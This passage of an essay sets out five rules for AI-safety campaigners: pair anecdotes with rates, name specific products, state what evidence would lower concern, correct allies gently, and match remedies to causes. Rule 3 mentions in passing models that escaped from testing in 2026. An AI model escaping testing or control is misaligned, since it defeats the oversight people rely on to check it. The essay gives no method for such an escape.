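### Five rules for campaigners

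1. State the rate along with the case. The missing children campaign lost its public when someone checked the number. A campaigner who tells the story of a teenager's death can add how many users show signs of planning suicide, admit that many of them would be suicidal anyway, and point out that companies do not have to disclose how often their chatbots answer such people badly. Put like that, the gap in the figures becomes something to demand.

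2. Name the product and not "AI". People in Longoni's experiments stopped blaming one algorithm for another's mistakes once they learned that the two had little in common. A campaigner may be tempted to let the blame spread, but it will reach software that reads X-rays as easily as the models that cause the worry. Someone who fears catastrophe can say "models more capable than any now on sale" and be just as alarming.

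3. Say what would lower your concern. An advocate worried by the models that escaped from testing in 2026 could promise to lower a published estimate if independent testers tried for two years to provoke another escape and failed. If no result would change the estimate, listeners are entitled to treat it as a creed.

4. Correct allies' errors, beginning with what they have right. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* warns that corrections about data centres sound like experts scolding the ignorant, and it is probably right about the tone. Karen Hao's correction is a good model. She admitted her error about the Chilean data centre and kept to the part of her argument that survived it. It is also safer to hear of a mistake from a friend than from the industry.

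5. Match the remedy to the cause. The test is whether the proposed law would have prevented the case that campaigners cite for it. When a remedy fails this test, a campaigner may still have good reasons to support it, but should give those reasons and leave the victim's name out of it.
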